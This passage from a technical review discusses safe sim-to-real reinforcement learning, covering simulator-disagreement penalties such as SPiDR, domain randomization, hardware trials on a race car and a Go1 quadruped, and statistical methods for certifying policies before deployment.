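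In the counterexample, all the simulators are identical. Their predicted next states still vary because each simulator moves the robot to one of two states at random. With many comparison simulators, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the bold action and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the cautious one. This variance comes only from chance within each simulator, so it would be the same if the simulators were perfectly accurate. The penalty is also slightly larger for the cautious action, even though that action is safer.

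SPiDR can still find the cautious action in this example, but only when λ is exactly 3.6, where that action just fits the penalized budget and the result is safe. With λ = 1, the best policy takes the bold action in 73% of runs, and its real cost is 6.06, above the budget of 5.4. With any λ above 3.6, even the cautious action exceeds the penalized budget, so no policy is feasible.

The same reasoning applies to any penalty computed from simulators alone. A set of simulators may be accurate for one real machine and inaccurate for another, but it produces the same data, and therefore the same penalty, for both. The information that distinguishes the two machines has to come from outside the simulators, and in SPiDR it enters through λ.

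As and colleagues recommend estimating the typical size of v in simulation and starting with values of λ that make the penalty about as large as the cost. The designer then tests policies on the real system, starting with the largest λ and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. They argue that the first deployment is safe if the initial λ is large enough, and that the designer can choose that value from prior knowledge, such as how faithful the simulator is. The first policy can therefore be safe without real data if the designer's judgment is right, but the choice of the final policy depends on real measurements. Each test at a lower λ risks violating the constraint, and a few runs can miss a cost that is slightly over budget.

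Another drawback of using variance as a stand-in for distance is that halving the spread of the simulators' predictions cuts the variance to a quarter. If the mismatch shrinks in proportion to the spread, a λ that exactly covers it where the standard deviation is 0.1 m/s covers only a tenth of it where the standard deviation is 0.01 m/s. The designer therefore has to set λ for the places where the simulators disagree little, which makes the penalty excessive where they disagree a lot.

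### Parameters outside the range

Disagreement among the simulators is the best guide to their error when the real system differs from them only in a parameter that training randomizes. Suppose the vehicle has ξ = 3.5 and the training range is 4 to 8. In a braking step of 0.1 seconds, the real vehicle loses 0.35 m/s and the simulated ones lose up to 0.8 m/s, so the largest mismatch is 0.45 m/s. The standard deviation of the simulated speeds is 0.115 m/s. Both the mismatch and the standard deviation halve if the vehicle brakes at half strength, and both are zero when it coasts. The mismatch is always 3.9 times the standard deviation, so the simulators disagree wherever they are wrong.

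If changing the parameter ξ by one unit moves the next state by at most K(s, a), the mismatch between a simulator and the real system is at most K(s, a) times the distance between their parameters. A real system slightly outside the range can then differ only slightly from the nearest simulator at each step, but the designer still has to state how far outside it might be. With several parameters, the sum of variances also does not show which one causes the disagreement, so a harmless parameter with a wide range can dominate the penalty.

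When engineers leave a parameter fixed in training, every simulator uses the same value for it, so differences between the simulators cannot reveal an error in it. As and colleagues built such cases in five simulated tasks. For example, they randomized the motor strength of a cart that swings up a pole but changed the pole's length only in the tests. In a navigation task, they randomized the motors but kept the mass and joint damping fixed in training. SPiDR met the budgets in these tests, plausibly because errors in the fixed and randomized parameters can matter in the same situations. In the pole task, errors in pole length and motor strength can both matter most when the motor pushes hard or the pole is nearly upright. There, v was generally higher for stronger pushes and, apart from the zero action, highest near the upright position. SPiDR cannot rely on this overlap when the fixed parameter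 matters in other situations.

Continuity can also fail. If a foot slips at friction just below the range but grips at friction just inside it, a small change in ξ produces a large change in the next state, and K is very large at that point. The foot may grip in every simulator inside the range, so the penalty there is close to zero.

### Effects that no simulator contains

An effect outside the model family doesn't correspond to any distance in ξ. Suppose the real brakes respond 0.1 seconds late, while the brakes in every simulator respond immediately. At 8.94 m/s, the vehicle travels an extra 0.89 metres before it starts to slow down, so a vehicle with ξ = 4, which would have stopped exactly at the line, overshoots it by that distance.

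The Wasserstein bound can account for the delay if the designer knows about it. In the first braking step, the simulated vehicle loses 0.4 m/s and the real one loses nothing. Each metre per second adds just under 2.2 metres to the stopping distance, so with the cost measured in metres past the line, the speed mismatch accounts for 0.87 metres. The real vehicle is also 2 centimetres further along after that step, which brings the total to 0.89 metres. For this calculation, the state must include the time since the driver pressed the brake, because otherwise two vehicles at the same position and speed could have different next speeds. The bound assumes that the simulators and the real system have the same states, so the designer has to add this variable to a simulator in which it has no effect.

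The simulators' disagreement can't be used to detect the delay, because their variance is about 0.013 per braking step whether the real delay is zero, 0.1 or 0.5 seconds. If an engineer has measured ξ precisely and every simulator uses 8 m/s², the variance is zero, the vehicle approaches at 12.65 m/s, and a delay of 0.1 seconds carries it 1.26 metres past the line. The theorem about v doesn't help either. Even if the next speed has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the KL divergence of the delayed vehicle from the average simulator is about 11 in the first braking step, far above 0.75.

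The penalty may still prevent the overshoot by making the vehicle drive more slowly. At λ = 0.5 the speed is 8.66 m/s, and a vehicle with ξ = 4 and the 0.1-second delay passes the line by 23 centimetres. At λ = 0.55 the speed is 7.87 m/s, and the same vehicle stops almost 1.5 metres before the line. This works because braking varies across the simulators and the delay also affects braking, so a policy that reduces the risk from one reduces the risk from the other.

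A penalty on disagreement among simulators can push a policy toward a hazard when all the simulators share the same error. Suppose the road has a side lane of loose gravel that slows vehicles down without braking, and all the simulators give the gravel the same fixed drag. Using the lane then incurs no penalty, and a large penalty weight λ makes it attractive. If the real gravel has frozen solid, the penalty has steered the vehicle away from a surface the simulators disagreed about and onto one they all modeled wrongly.

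Research on learned predictors has found the same limitation. A common way to estimate a neural network's uncertainty is to train several networks and measure the variance of their predictions. *DEUP* (2021) notes that such measures do not account for bias in the models, and *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) explains that an ensemble's members all come from the same class of models. In an experiment in *Position* (2025), an ensemble's estimate of uncertainty due to lack of knowledge stayed low in a region where its predictions were clearly wrong. The problem is worse for randomized simulators because they share the same equations and differ only in the numbers an engineer chose to vary. Their variance doesn't fall as evidence about the machine accumulates, unless someone narrows μ to fit that evidence.

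Widening the range of a simulator's parameters doesn't add a mechanism that the simulator leaves out. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car with a simplified model that ignores the interaction between tyres and ground, then tested it with a model that includes tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour. They widened the range of the throttle parameter in steps from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but plain domain randomization exceeded the safety budget in the tests at every width. They suggest that a larger range can improve safety in some problems, but that a guarantee requires pessimism, meaning an explicit allowance for the mismatch between the simulator and the real system.

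Engineers have to add the missing mechanism to the simulator itself. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) show how much an omission can matter. They trained two controllers to balance a pendulum on a cart, one using a detailed model and the other using a linear model without damping and with simplified inertia. They didn't randomize the physical parameters. Both worked in simulation. On the real apparatus, the controller from the linear model failed in three of five runs, and in the other two it kept the pendulum up for more than 40 seconds while the cart shook back and forth. The controller from the detailed model balanced the pendulum and recovered after taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees.

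The omission had looked harmless because the neglected parameters had relatively little influence on the pendulum's motion when Xu and Tran simulated it without a controller. With the controllers running, the cart's damping ranked fifth of twelve parameters in influence for the controller trained without it, and ninth for the one trained with it. They suggest that the missing damping was one of the main reasons for the failures. A motor constant ranked second for the controller trained without damping, and a small error in that constant could also have contributed. An engineer who checks which parameters matter before training can reach the wrong conclusion, because the influence of a missing effect depends on which states the policy drives the system into.

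Running the finished policy in a more detailed simulator is a better check, but it can only find effects that the simulator includes. In the detailed model, the controller from the linear model let the cart drift slightly past its 0.2-metre limit. It met the balancing and track requirements from 20% of the sampled starting states, compared with 57% for the other controller.

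## What have experiments found about constraint violations after transfer?

An effect that every simulator omits shows up only on the real machine. Many transfer experiments, such as Peng and colleagues' puck pushing, count successes, but a robot can succeed at its task while exceeding a safety budget. In 2025, As and colleagues trained policies in simulation under a safety budget, ran them on two real robots and compared the safety cost measured on the robots with the budget.

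### A race car and a four-legged robot

The first robot was a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. Each step inside an obstacle's radius incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so doubling the speed quadrupled the cost. Each step outside the arena incurred a cost of 1. Training varied a throttle parameter, which controls how fast the car can drive, between 0.4 and 0.6. The project's code lists the other randomization settings. The simulator ignored the interaction between the tyres and the ground, so the real car was outside the family of simulators used in training.

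The second robot, a commercial four-legged Unitree Go1, had to follow commands to walk and turn on flat ground. It held each command for 1,000 control steps, then followed roughly the opposite command for another 1,000. Each step had a cost of 1 if any joint had moved past 75% of its limit in either direction. Large joint movements can make the legs collide, which can cause a fall or damage the hardware. A joint can pass the 75% mark without hitting anything, so the cost is an early warning.

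In their experiments, As and colleagues compared SPiDR, which adds a penalty where the randomized simulators disagree, with domain randomization that averages the constraint across simulators. They trained five policies per method from different random seeds and tested each policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1.

On both robots, the policies trained with domain randomization met the budget in simulation but far exceeded it on the hardware. SPiDR's policies stayed within the budget. The paper plots the costs measured on the hardware but doesn't give the numbers.

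Domain randomization also earned less reward on the car, because the car often overshot the goal. SPiDR's policies drove more slowly and stopped at the goal. The car failed much as the braking vehicle did, by approaching too fast for its real dynamics, so SPiDR's extra caution improved both safety and reward. On the Go1, the reward fell by a similar amount for both methods when the policies moved to the hardware. The robot trained with plain domain randomization therefore seems to have walked about as well as the other, but its joints were too often near their limits, a violation that could not be detected from the reward alone.

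As and colleagues then repeated the Go1 experiment with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from fresh runs of the current policy, instead of soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored data. Domain randomization again met the budget only in simulation, while SPiDR also met it on the robot, so domain randomization's violation on the robot was not specific to SAC.

As and colleagues also tested RAMU, which trains in a single environment and perturbs the recorded transitions. On the Go1, its policies followed the commands in only 12% of trials (with a standard error of 4.8 points) and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's policies completed every trial without falling. As and colleagues ran RAMU with its default settings and without domain randomization. They note that the two could be combined and suspect that training in one simulator caused the falls. The comparison is evidence that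 RAMU alone isn't enough for this robot, but it doesn't show how well RAMU would do if it were tuned and combined with domain randomization.

### Could a smaller budget have fixed the car?

A simpler remedy is to train with a smaller budget than the real one. As and colleagues tried this with simulated budgets of 7.5 and 0. These reduced the cost on the real car but didn't bring it within the limit.

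A simulated budget of 0 requires a cost of zero in practically every simulator in the range, because the budget applies to the average cost and costs are never negative. The training algorithm never found a policy that met this budget, even in simulation. As and colleagues say that common methods for constrained problems often struggle with a budget of zero. The experiment therefore shows that budget tightening failed in practice with this algorithm, but not how a policy with zero cost in every simulator would have behaved on the real car.

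Another objection is that a smaller budget is equivalent to applying the same penalty at every state and action. A penalty large enough for the states where the simulator is badly wrong is too large for the states where it is accurate.

### How much the hardware trials can establish

The experiments ran few trials. A car that crashes in one run out of ten will still get through five runs without crashing 59% of the time, and a robot that falls in one run out of ten will get through ten runs without falling 35% of the time. The car's runs also started from roughly the same place, with the same goal and obstacles, so they test whether the policy's behaviour on one route is repeatable. Testing five policies per method makes the comparison between methods more reliable, but a designer deploys one policy, and the mean over five can be within the budget while one of them exceeds it.

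Rare, severe events are the hardest to detect this way. Suppose a car touches an obstacle lightly in 99 runs out of 100 and hits it at ten times the speed in the other. The hard collision has 100 times the kinetic energy, so it adds about as much to the long-run average cost as all the light touches together. Five trials would miss it 95% of the time, and the measured cost would then be about half the true one. The Go1's cost has a different limitation, because it counts a joint slightly past the 75% mark the same as one at its mechanical limit.

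As and colleagues designed SPiDR and used the real robots to help choose its penalty weight λ. On the car they tried weights of 45, 55, 60 and 65, and they report that the policy with λ = 45 met the budget and reached the goal. They did not tune domain randomization on the robots in the same way, apart from the smaller budgets on the car. This difference makes SPiDR's success less surprising, but it doesn't explain why domain randomization met its budget in simulation and broke it on two quite different machines.

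The cause of that failure is harder to identify. The real robot might be a rare case within the training range, fall outside that range, or behave in ways the simulator can't reproduce with any parameter values. For the car, the missing tyre forces are an obvious possible cause. For the Go1, the published results don't show which of the three applies. As and colleagues report the simulated cost as an average over simulators, so the policy may have exceeded the budget in some of them, and the real robot may resemble one of those.

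### Six simulated stand-ins

Simulated tests can isolate a cause because the experimenter knows exactly how the test system differs from the training simulators. As and colleagues built six such tests and ran each with five seeds. Four come from the Real-World RL suite, a set of simulated control tasks with safety limits and adjustable physics, and one comes from Safety Gym, a navigation benchmark. The sixth is the race car again, with a more realistic simulator standing in for the real car. In the table, a gear is the factor that converts a motor command into force. Numbers after a multiplication sign are multiples of the default value, the throttle range gives the parameter's actual values, and all other numbers are changes from the default.

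| Task | What the cost records | Varied in training | Changed only in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart swinging up a pole | Cart too far along its track | Gear, 0 to +5 | Pole length, ±0.25 |
| Two-legged walker | Joints moving too fast | Gear, 0 to +20 | Torso length, ±0.75 |
| Four-legged runner | Joints past their limits | Two sets of gears, ×0.75 to ×1.5 | Third set of gears, ×0.5 to ×2; torso density, ±300; friction, −0.95 to 0 |
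| Walking humanoid | Joints past their limits | Hip gears, ±20 or ±60 | Knee gear, ±40; friction, ±0.05 |
| Point robot among vases | Collisions and time in hazard zones | Two gears, ±0.2 and ±0.1 | Damping, down to ×0.6; mass, up to ×1.05 |
| Simulated race car | Collisions and leaving the arena | Throttle, 0.4 to 0.6 | Tyre forces and detailed motor behaviour |

In the first five tasks, the tests vary a parameter that training held fixed, so the test systems are outside the randomization range but inside the model family. In the sixth, they are outside the family. Policies trained with domain randomization or in a single simulator exceeded the budget in all six tasks, while SPiDR always met it. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the four tasks from the Real-World RL suite. On the race car, only SPiDR stayed within the budget.

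A small change in dynamics was enough to make the averaged constraint fail on the point robot. In the tests, the robot's gears varied less than in training and its mass rose by at most 5%, so the main change was weaker damping. Because the budget was already used up in simulation, any change that makes the task slightly more dangerous pushes the cost over the limit.

As and colleagues also measured the difference between each policy's cost in the tests and its cost in training. In all six tasks, training with plain domain randomization underestimated the test cost by more than training with SPiDR did. The penalty λ·v was larger than the measured difference in every task, as SPiDR's safety argument requires, but on the humanoid the two were almost equal.

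Some of their other tests concern how much the result depends on details:

- They varied the number of comparison simulators from 1 to 128 on three tasks. With 8 or more, the cost stayed within the budget on all three, and up to 32 simulators added little training time.
- On a task where a cart balances a pole, they varied the width of the gear's range and tried nine values of λ. A value of 0.6 met the budget at every width, but it gave up some reward.
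- They trained a policy for the cart that swings up a pole using only small greyscale images. It met the budget in the tests, with a penalty computed from the simulator's true state.

A further test on the balancing task paired PPO with SauteRL, which tracks the cost used so far in a run and penalizes the policy once it passes the budget. SauteRL aims to keep nearly every run within the budget, not just the average. This stricter enforcement in simulation did not correct for simulator error, as domain randomization still exceeded the budget in the changed simulators. Adding a large enough penalty brought the cost within the budget.

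Han and Feng's navigation tests, also simulated, showed the same failure in 2026, when ordinary domain randomization went far over its cost limit.

### An older comparison with the right and the wrong parameter

Queeney and Benosman's 2023 results for RAMU are dated and come entirely from simulation. They are still useful because they include two versions of domain randomization, one that varied the parameter later changed in the tests and one that varied a different parameter.

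The experiments used five tasks from the Real-World RL suite: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking and running with a two-legged robot and with a four-legged robot. Each run had 1,000 steps, each unsafe step had a cost of 1, and the budget was 100, so a policy that was unsafe for a tenth of every run still met the constraint. Five policies were trained per task, and each ran ten times in every test environment.

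| Method | Share of cases within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained training in one simulator | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization, different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU without risk aversion | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomization, same parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Training against an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

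A case here is one policy in one test environment, and the reward and cost are relative to training in one simulator. The version of domain randomization that varied the right parameter trained on a subset of the test environments, so some of its test systems were inside the randomization range and others were outside. During training, the adversary took over the robot's actions 5% of the time and chose the ones that maximized cost. It was absent from the tests.

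Varying the parameter that later changed raised the share of cases within the budget by 25 percentage points, while varying a different parameter raised it by only 4. Most of the safety benefit therefore depended on knowing which parameter would change.

The differences among the best methods are much less certain. Each method has 25 policies, so a single policy failing in all its test environments would cause a gap of four points, the same size as the gap between RAMU and domain randomization. RAMU matched or beat both versions of domain randomization on four of the five tasks. Its random perturbations, without risk aversion, account for 23 of the 29 points it gained over training in one simulator.

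In these tests, domain randomization with the wrong parameter met the budget in 55% of cases, but it failed all six tests by As and colleagues. The two groups counted violations differently, which may explain part of the gap. Suppose the budget is 100 and a policy has a cost of 50 in 55% of the test environments and 200 in the rest. Queeney and Benosman would record that the policy met the budget in 55% of cases. As and colleagues compare the average cost in the tests with the budget, so they would get 117.5 and record a violation.

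RAMU's results also show the limits of testing in simulation instead of on a real robot. RAMU met the budget in 80% of cases when the tests changed one simulator parameter, but its policies fell in most trials on the real Go1. A real robot differs from its simulator in many ways at once, which tests that vary a single parameter don't reproduce.

Two other older projects, Lee and others (2023) and Kim and others (2024), put constraints on real legged robots. According to As and colleagues, a rival team, both combined domain randomization with cost budgets for walking but used the budgets mainly to shape the style of the gait. As and colleagues also describe the evaluations as largely qualitative, with the constraints checked in simulation. If this is accurate, these projects provide little evidence about whether a budget still holds after transfer.

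### A benchmark from October 2026

In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 methods for robust reinforcement learning under 273 changes to their environments. Almost all of these tests measure reward, and only one task, which is simulated, measures cost against a budget. In this task, a Franka robot arm has to pull a drawer open by more than 0.30 metres. Cost accumulates when the arm's joints pass their limits, and the budget is 20 per run.

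The tests moved one parameter at a time beyond its training range and left the others randomized as in training:

| Parameter | Training range | Test values |
|---|---|---|
| Robot friction | 0.8 to 1.25 | 0.4 and 1.8 |
| Handle friction | 1.0 to 1.25 static, 1.25 to 1.5 dynamic | 0.5 and 2.0 |
| Cabinet mass | ×0.8 to ×1.2 | ×0.6 and ×1.4 |
| Arm stiffness | ×0.9 to ×1.1 | ×0.75 and ×1.25 |
| Arm damping | ×0.9 to ×1.1 | ×0.75 and ×1.25 |
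| Drawer damping | ×0.5 to ×1.5 | ×0.25 and ×2.0 |
| Delay of actions | 0 to 2 steps | 3 and 4 steps |

Each method had 5,376 test runs, 128 for each combination of three training seeds and 14 test conditions. Domain randomization and SPiDR both opened the drawer in 99.6% of runs. SPiDR stayed within the cost budget in 84% of them and domain randomization in 0%.

That contrast doesn't test the averaged constraint. The benchmark measures the same cost for constrained and unconstrained methods, but its domain randomization appears to have trained on reward alone. Such training doesn't penalize a policy for moving its joints close to their limits, so the policy would probably have exceeded the budget inside the training range too. A fair comparison would train domain randomization with a budget of 20, which is SPiDR with its penalty set to zero. The benchmark does show that training on many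 simulators doesn't by itself make a policy safe, even when the robot succeeds at its task almost every time.

SPiDR's 84% is also a different kind of result from those that As and colleagues reported, because it is the share of runs that stayed within the budget. SPiDR limits the average cost, which can't be determined from that share. If 84% of runs had no cost and the other 16% each had a cost of 100, the average would be 16, within the budget. If the other 16% each had a cost of 200, the average would be 32, over the budget. A designer who needs almost every run to stay within the budget would find 84% too low in either case.

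This larger test adds evidence for SPiDR, but it is only partly independent because Laixi Shi is an author of both papers. The benchmark also reports a safety score for a walking humanoid, which uses no cost budget and is the share of runs in which the robot stays upright for 20 seconds despite delayed actions. The two policies with the highest reward on that task stayed upright in only about a quarter of those runs.

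### Where the averaged constraint held

In both hardware experiments, domain randomization met its safety budget in the simulators it trained on but exceeded it on the real robot. Its best result outside training was in the RAMU comparison, where it met the budget in 76% of cases. Those tests changed a parameter that training had varied. It failed the six tests by As and colleagues, which changed something that training had held fixed. Its successes came when engineers had randomized the parameter that changed, and on a real machine they can't be sure which one that is.

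Even with the right parameter, about a quarter of the cases exceeded the budget. Some of those test environments were outside the training range, but theory predicts some failures inside it as well. If a policy's average cost across the training simulators equals the budget, its cost must exceed the budget in some of them unless the cost is the same in practically all of them.

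## Can a policy trained in simulation be certified before it is deployed?

As and colleagues discovered that the averaged constraint had failed when they ran the policies on the robots. Certifying a policy before deployment means showing, with a stated probability of error, that it will satisfy its safety constraint. The evidence can come from simulators, from a setting between simulation and reality, or from the real system while another policy controls it, and each source supports a different claim.

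### Testing in fresh simulators

The easiest check needs no hardware. An engineer trains a policy, freezes it, draws new simulators from μ and runs the policy in each. If the policy violated its constraint in more than 1% of the simulators that μ produces, the chance of seeing no violation in 459 draws would be below 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 1%. So 459 tests without a violation show, at 99% confidence, that the policy violates its constraint in at most 1% of simulators drawn from μ. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on how many parameters vary or which algorithm trained the policy.

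The test often rejects policies that meet the requirement. At 8.98 m/s, a policy overshoots on 0.8% of the 4–8 m/s² fleet, but it passes all 459 tests only 2.5% of the time. A policy that fails in 0.1% of simulators passes 63% of the time. If one violation is allowed, the test needs 662 simulators for the same confidence, and the policy with the 0.1% failure rate passes 86% of the time.

The test simulators must be new, because training has already fitted the policy to the old ones. Testing more policies also weakens the result. If an engineer tests 20 policies that each fail in slightly more than 1% of simulators, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%. Cutting the allowed chance of wrongly passing a policy in each test to a twentieth fixes this, and raises the number of simulators needed only from 459 to 757.

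When the simulators are noisy, a single run in each isn't enough to determine the expected cost there. If none of these runs contains a violation, the test shows that at most 1% of new runs would contain one, whether because of the simulator or the noise.

Calafiore, Campi and Garatti developed a related method, the scenario approach, in the 2000s. It puts the sampled simulators into the training problem itself, which asks for the best policy that satisfies the constraint in all N of them. If the problem is convex (roughly, any mixture of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable) and has n adjustable numbers, then

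$$\Pr\big[\text{more than a share } \varepsilon \text{ of simulators violate}\big] \le \sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\binom{N}{i}\,\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

The probability on the left is over the draw of the N simulators. In the braking example, speed is the only adjustable number, so the sum reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ and 459 simulators are again enough. The weakest simulator sets the speed, typically at about 8.95 m/s. Two adjustable numbers require 662 simulators and ten require almost 1,900, because each added number gives the optimizer another way to fit the sample.

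This theorem doesn't cover neural network training, which isn't a convex problem. Even if it did, its formula would require about 10 million simulators for a policy with 100,000 weights. It is easier to support the same claim by freezing the trained policy and testing it in newly sampled simulators.

The results of both methods apply only to μ. If μ covers braking decelerations from 4 to 8 m/s², a policy that drives a vehicle at 8.94 m/s passes any number of tests, but a real vehicle that brakes at 3.5 m/s² still overshoots.

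### A setting between simulation and reality

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) adds a stage between the training simulator and the real world, which Tangri and Calliess describe as a high-fidelity intermediate environment combined with a learned shield. The shield consists of a backup policy trained only to avoid failure and a network that estimates whether the backup could still prevent one. When the estimated risk of the task policy's proposed action is too high, the backup policy acts instead. This makes exploration in the intermediate stage safer, but the shield is learned and can be wrong.

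The guarantee comes from a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The designer fixes a distribution P₀ over policies before the lab stage, and training in N lab environments turns it into another distribution P. In a common form of the bound, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the environments,

$$\text{failure rate in new environments} \le \text{failure rate in the lab} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

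The KL term raises the bound on the failure rate according to how far training moved the policies, which is why the same environments can be used for both training and certification. The resulting bound is looser than one from fresh environments. With 1,000 environments, δ = 0.01 and a KL divergence of 5, the square root is 0.083, so even if the policies never fail in those environments, the bound guarantees only a failure rate below 8.3%. For a frozen policy that never fails in 1,000 fresh environments, the bound would be 0.46%.

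The bound assumes that the new environments come from the same distribution as the lab's. For a navigating robot, it can cover unfamiliar rooms but not a floor more slippery than any in the lab. The lab, rather than the simulator, now has to represent the conditions the robot will meet once deployed.

*SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) evolves a varied collection of policies in simulation, then tries them on the real robot one run at a time. Two probabilistic models, which start from the simulated results, predict each policy's reward and safety. After every run, the algorithm updates both models with the new measurement and picks the most promising policy among those the safety model predicts to be safe.

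In the braking example, the collection would be a set of speeds. Suppose the real vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s² and the first trial is at 7 m/s. A simulator with ξ = 4 predicts a stop after 6.1 metres, but the vehicle needs 7. Correcting the model for this difference lowers its estimate of the highest safe speed from 8.94 to 8.37 m/s, the vehicle's true limit, without any vehicle having crossed the line. The correction works because the trial measures a distance. If it recorded only whether the vehicle crossed the line, the run at 7 m/s would not have revealed the error.

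SafeAPT assumes that its safety model is accurate enough to choose the next trial, and it chooses the first trial using the simulator alone. It is designed to keep violations rare during the search, but it doesn't rule them out.

### Judging a new policy by the old policy's runs

Often a safe controller is already running the real system, and a policy trained in simulation is a candidate to replace it. Tangri and Calliess's method, Dejavu, certifies the candidate using only runs of the current controller, so the candidate never acts on the real system until it has passed.

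Importance sampling can estimate a candidate policy's collision rate before it is deployed by reweighting runs recorded under the current policy. Suppose a delivery robot's current policy takes a short route in 20% of runs and a long one in 80%. The short route leads to a collision in 10% of runs and the long one in 1%, though nobody knows these rates. A candidate would take the short route in 30% of runs and the long one in 70%. Counting each recorded short run 1.5 times (0.3/0.2) and each long run 0.875 times (0.7/0.8) gives an average of 0.2 × 1.5 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.875 × 0.01 = 0.037 collisions per run, which equals the candidate's own rate, 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.01.

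The weights depend only on the two policies' action probabilities, which are known, and the collision rates come from recorded real-world runs. The calculation does not use the simulator, so an inaccurate simulator cannot bias it.

Over many steps, the weight of a cost is the product of the ratios for all actions up to that point, which can become extreme. Suppose the current braking policy draws its speed from a normal distribution with a mean of 8 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.3. The weights have a variance of 0.56 for a candidate with a mean of 8.2, but about 67,000 for one with a mean of 9, because nearly all the evidence would come from speeds that the current policy almost never chooses. If the current policy always drove at exactly 8 m/s, it would provide no evidence about any other speed.

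Tangri and Calliess therefore penalize the candidate during training for straying from the current policy, and they cap the product of the per-step ratios at e, about 2.72. They cap the product because capping each ratio at 1, as some common algorithms do, would keep the estimate from ever exceeding the current policy's cost, so the test could miss the candidates it is meant to catch.

### Betting against the candidate's being unsafe

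The weighted costs are only a sample, so the test needs an upper confidence bound on their mean. Dejavu obtains it from an imaginary gambler who bets that the mean is below some value m. Let Y be the weighted cost of a run, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and chooses a stake λ before seeing each run:

$$K_n = K_{n-1}\,\big(1+\lambda_n\,(m-Y_n)\big).$$

If the true mean is m or higher, no bet is favourable, and the expected capital never rises above 1. The probability that the capital *ever* reaches 1/α is then at most α, by an inequality Ville proved in 1939. A capital of 1/α is therefore strong evidence that the mean is below m. The upper bound on the mean is the largest m not yet rejected.

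In a simple case with direct runs, costs of 0 or 1, a limit of m = 0.1 and a constant stake of 0.5, a clean run multiplies the capital by 1.05 and an overshoot multiplies it by 0.55. If a tenth of runs overshoot, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the expected capital stays constant. To certify the policy at α = 0.05, the capital has to reach 1/α = 20. This takes 62 runs for a policy that never overshoots, about 84 for one that overshoots in 2% of runs, and about 180 for one that overshoots in 5%.

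The bound holds at all sample sizes simultaneously, so the engineer can check it after each batch of runs and stop as soon as the candidate passes. With an ordinary fixed-sample test, repeated checks would raise the error rate, because each one is another chance to pass by luck. In the experiments below, Dejavu checks after every 32 or 64 runs. It promotes the candidate when the upper bound, plus an allowance for costs after the last recorded step, is within the limit. It rejects a candidate that hasn't passed after a preset number of new runs, or earlier if the candidate is unlikely to pass.

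### One error budget for unlimited updates

A single test at level 0.05 approves an unsafe policy at most one time in twenty. A system that updates its policy a hundred times, testing each update at this level, could easily deploy an unsafe one. Dejavu sets a total error budget α for the life of the system and divides it among successive tests in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1.

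That alone would leave the tenth test less than a hundredth of the error budget, so it would need far more data than the first. Two rules reduce this waste. When a candidate passes, its test's share of the budget goes to the tests that follow. This is valid because a safe promotion uses up none of the allowed error, and after an unsafe one the guarantee has already failed, so later mistakes add nothing. When a candidate fails, the next one is tested on the same runs, plus new ones if needed. To keep this reuse valid, Dejavu fixes the levels of all tests against one baseline policy before collecting any of that policy's runs.

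With α = 0.075, the first test has a significance level of 0.019. If every candidate passes, the level rises toward 0.048 instead of shrinking to zero. Tangri and Calliess prove that the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy is at most α plus the probability that the first policy was unsafe.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The first policy is safe, by construction or by a test on its own runs.
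- No product of weights exceeds the cap.
- Neither the runs of the current policy nor the results of earlier tests on them influence the candidate. A designer who responds to a refusal by tightening the simulated budget breaks this condition for the next test on the same runs.
- Runs are independent, start from the same distribution of states and follow dynamics that don't change.

### What the simulator's quality changes

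A poor simulator produces poor candidate policies. If the simulator is too optimistic, a candidate's real cost is closer to the limit than it was in simulation, or above it. The test then needs more runs to distinguish the cost from the limit, or it does not certify the policy. The amount of data needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the gap between the cost and the limit.

The number of runs needed can be large. On a simulated runner with a cost limit of 5, a single weighted run can in principle have a cost of up to 272, because weights are capped at 2.72 and the discounted horizon is 100 steps. Tangri and Calliess prove a lower bound under which a first candidate needs on average at least 1,060 runs if its cost is 3, and at least about 530 if its cost is 1. They allow only 1,024 new runs per test, so many safe candidates with a moderate margin would fail.

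They ran Dejavu on three tasks with 20 random seeds each. In every task a "production" simulator with harsher dynamics stood in for the real system:

| | Runner (HalfCheetahVelocity) | Navigation (PointGoal) | Frozen lake (IcyLake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step costs 1 when the agent | exceeds 3.21 m/s | is in a hazard or by a wall | is on an icy tile |
| Cost limit | 5 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Production compared with the training simulator | Motors 10–30% stronger, up to 10% less mass, up to 20% less damping | Motors 10–30% stronger, 10–35% less damping, mass −10% to +5%, actions one step late | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time instead of 50% |
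| Mean production steps used | 9.57 million | 8.65 million | 0.80 million |
| Mean capped weight | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Dejavu stayed within its 10% lifetime error budget on all three and earned more reward than the other safe methods. High-confidence policy improvement, a 2015 method that also tests candidates on the current policy's data but fixes the amount of data in advance, was safe and barely improved. Constrained policy optimization, which learns directly in production, earned the most reward but often exceeded the limit. SPiDR stayed safe with less reward. It trained without production data, but Tangri and Calliess chose its penalty weight by testing about five values on three production seeds each, and they left those trials out of their data counts.

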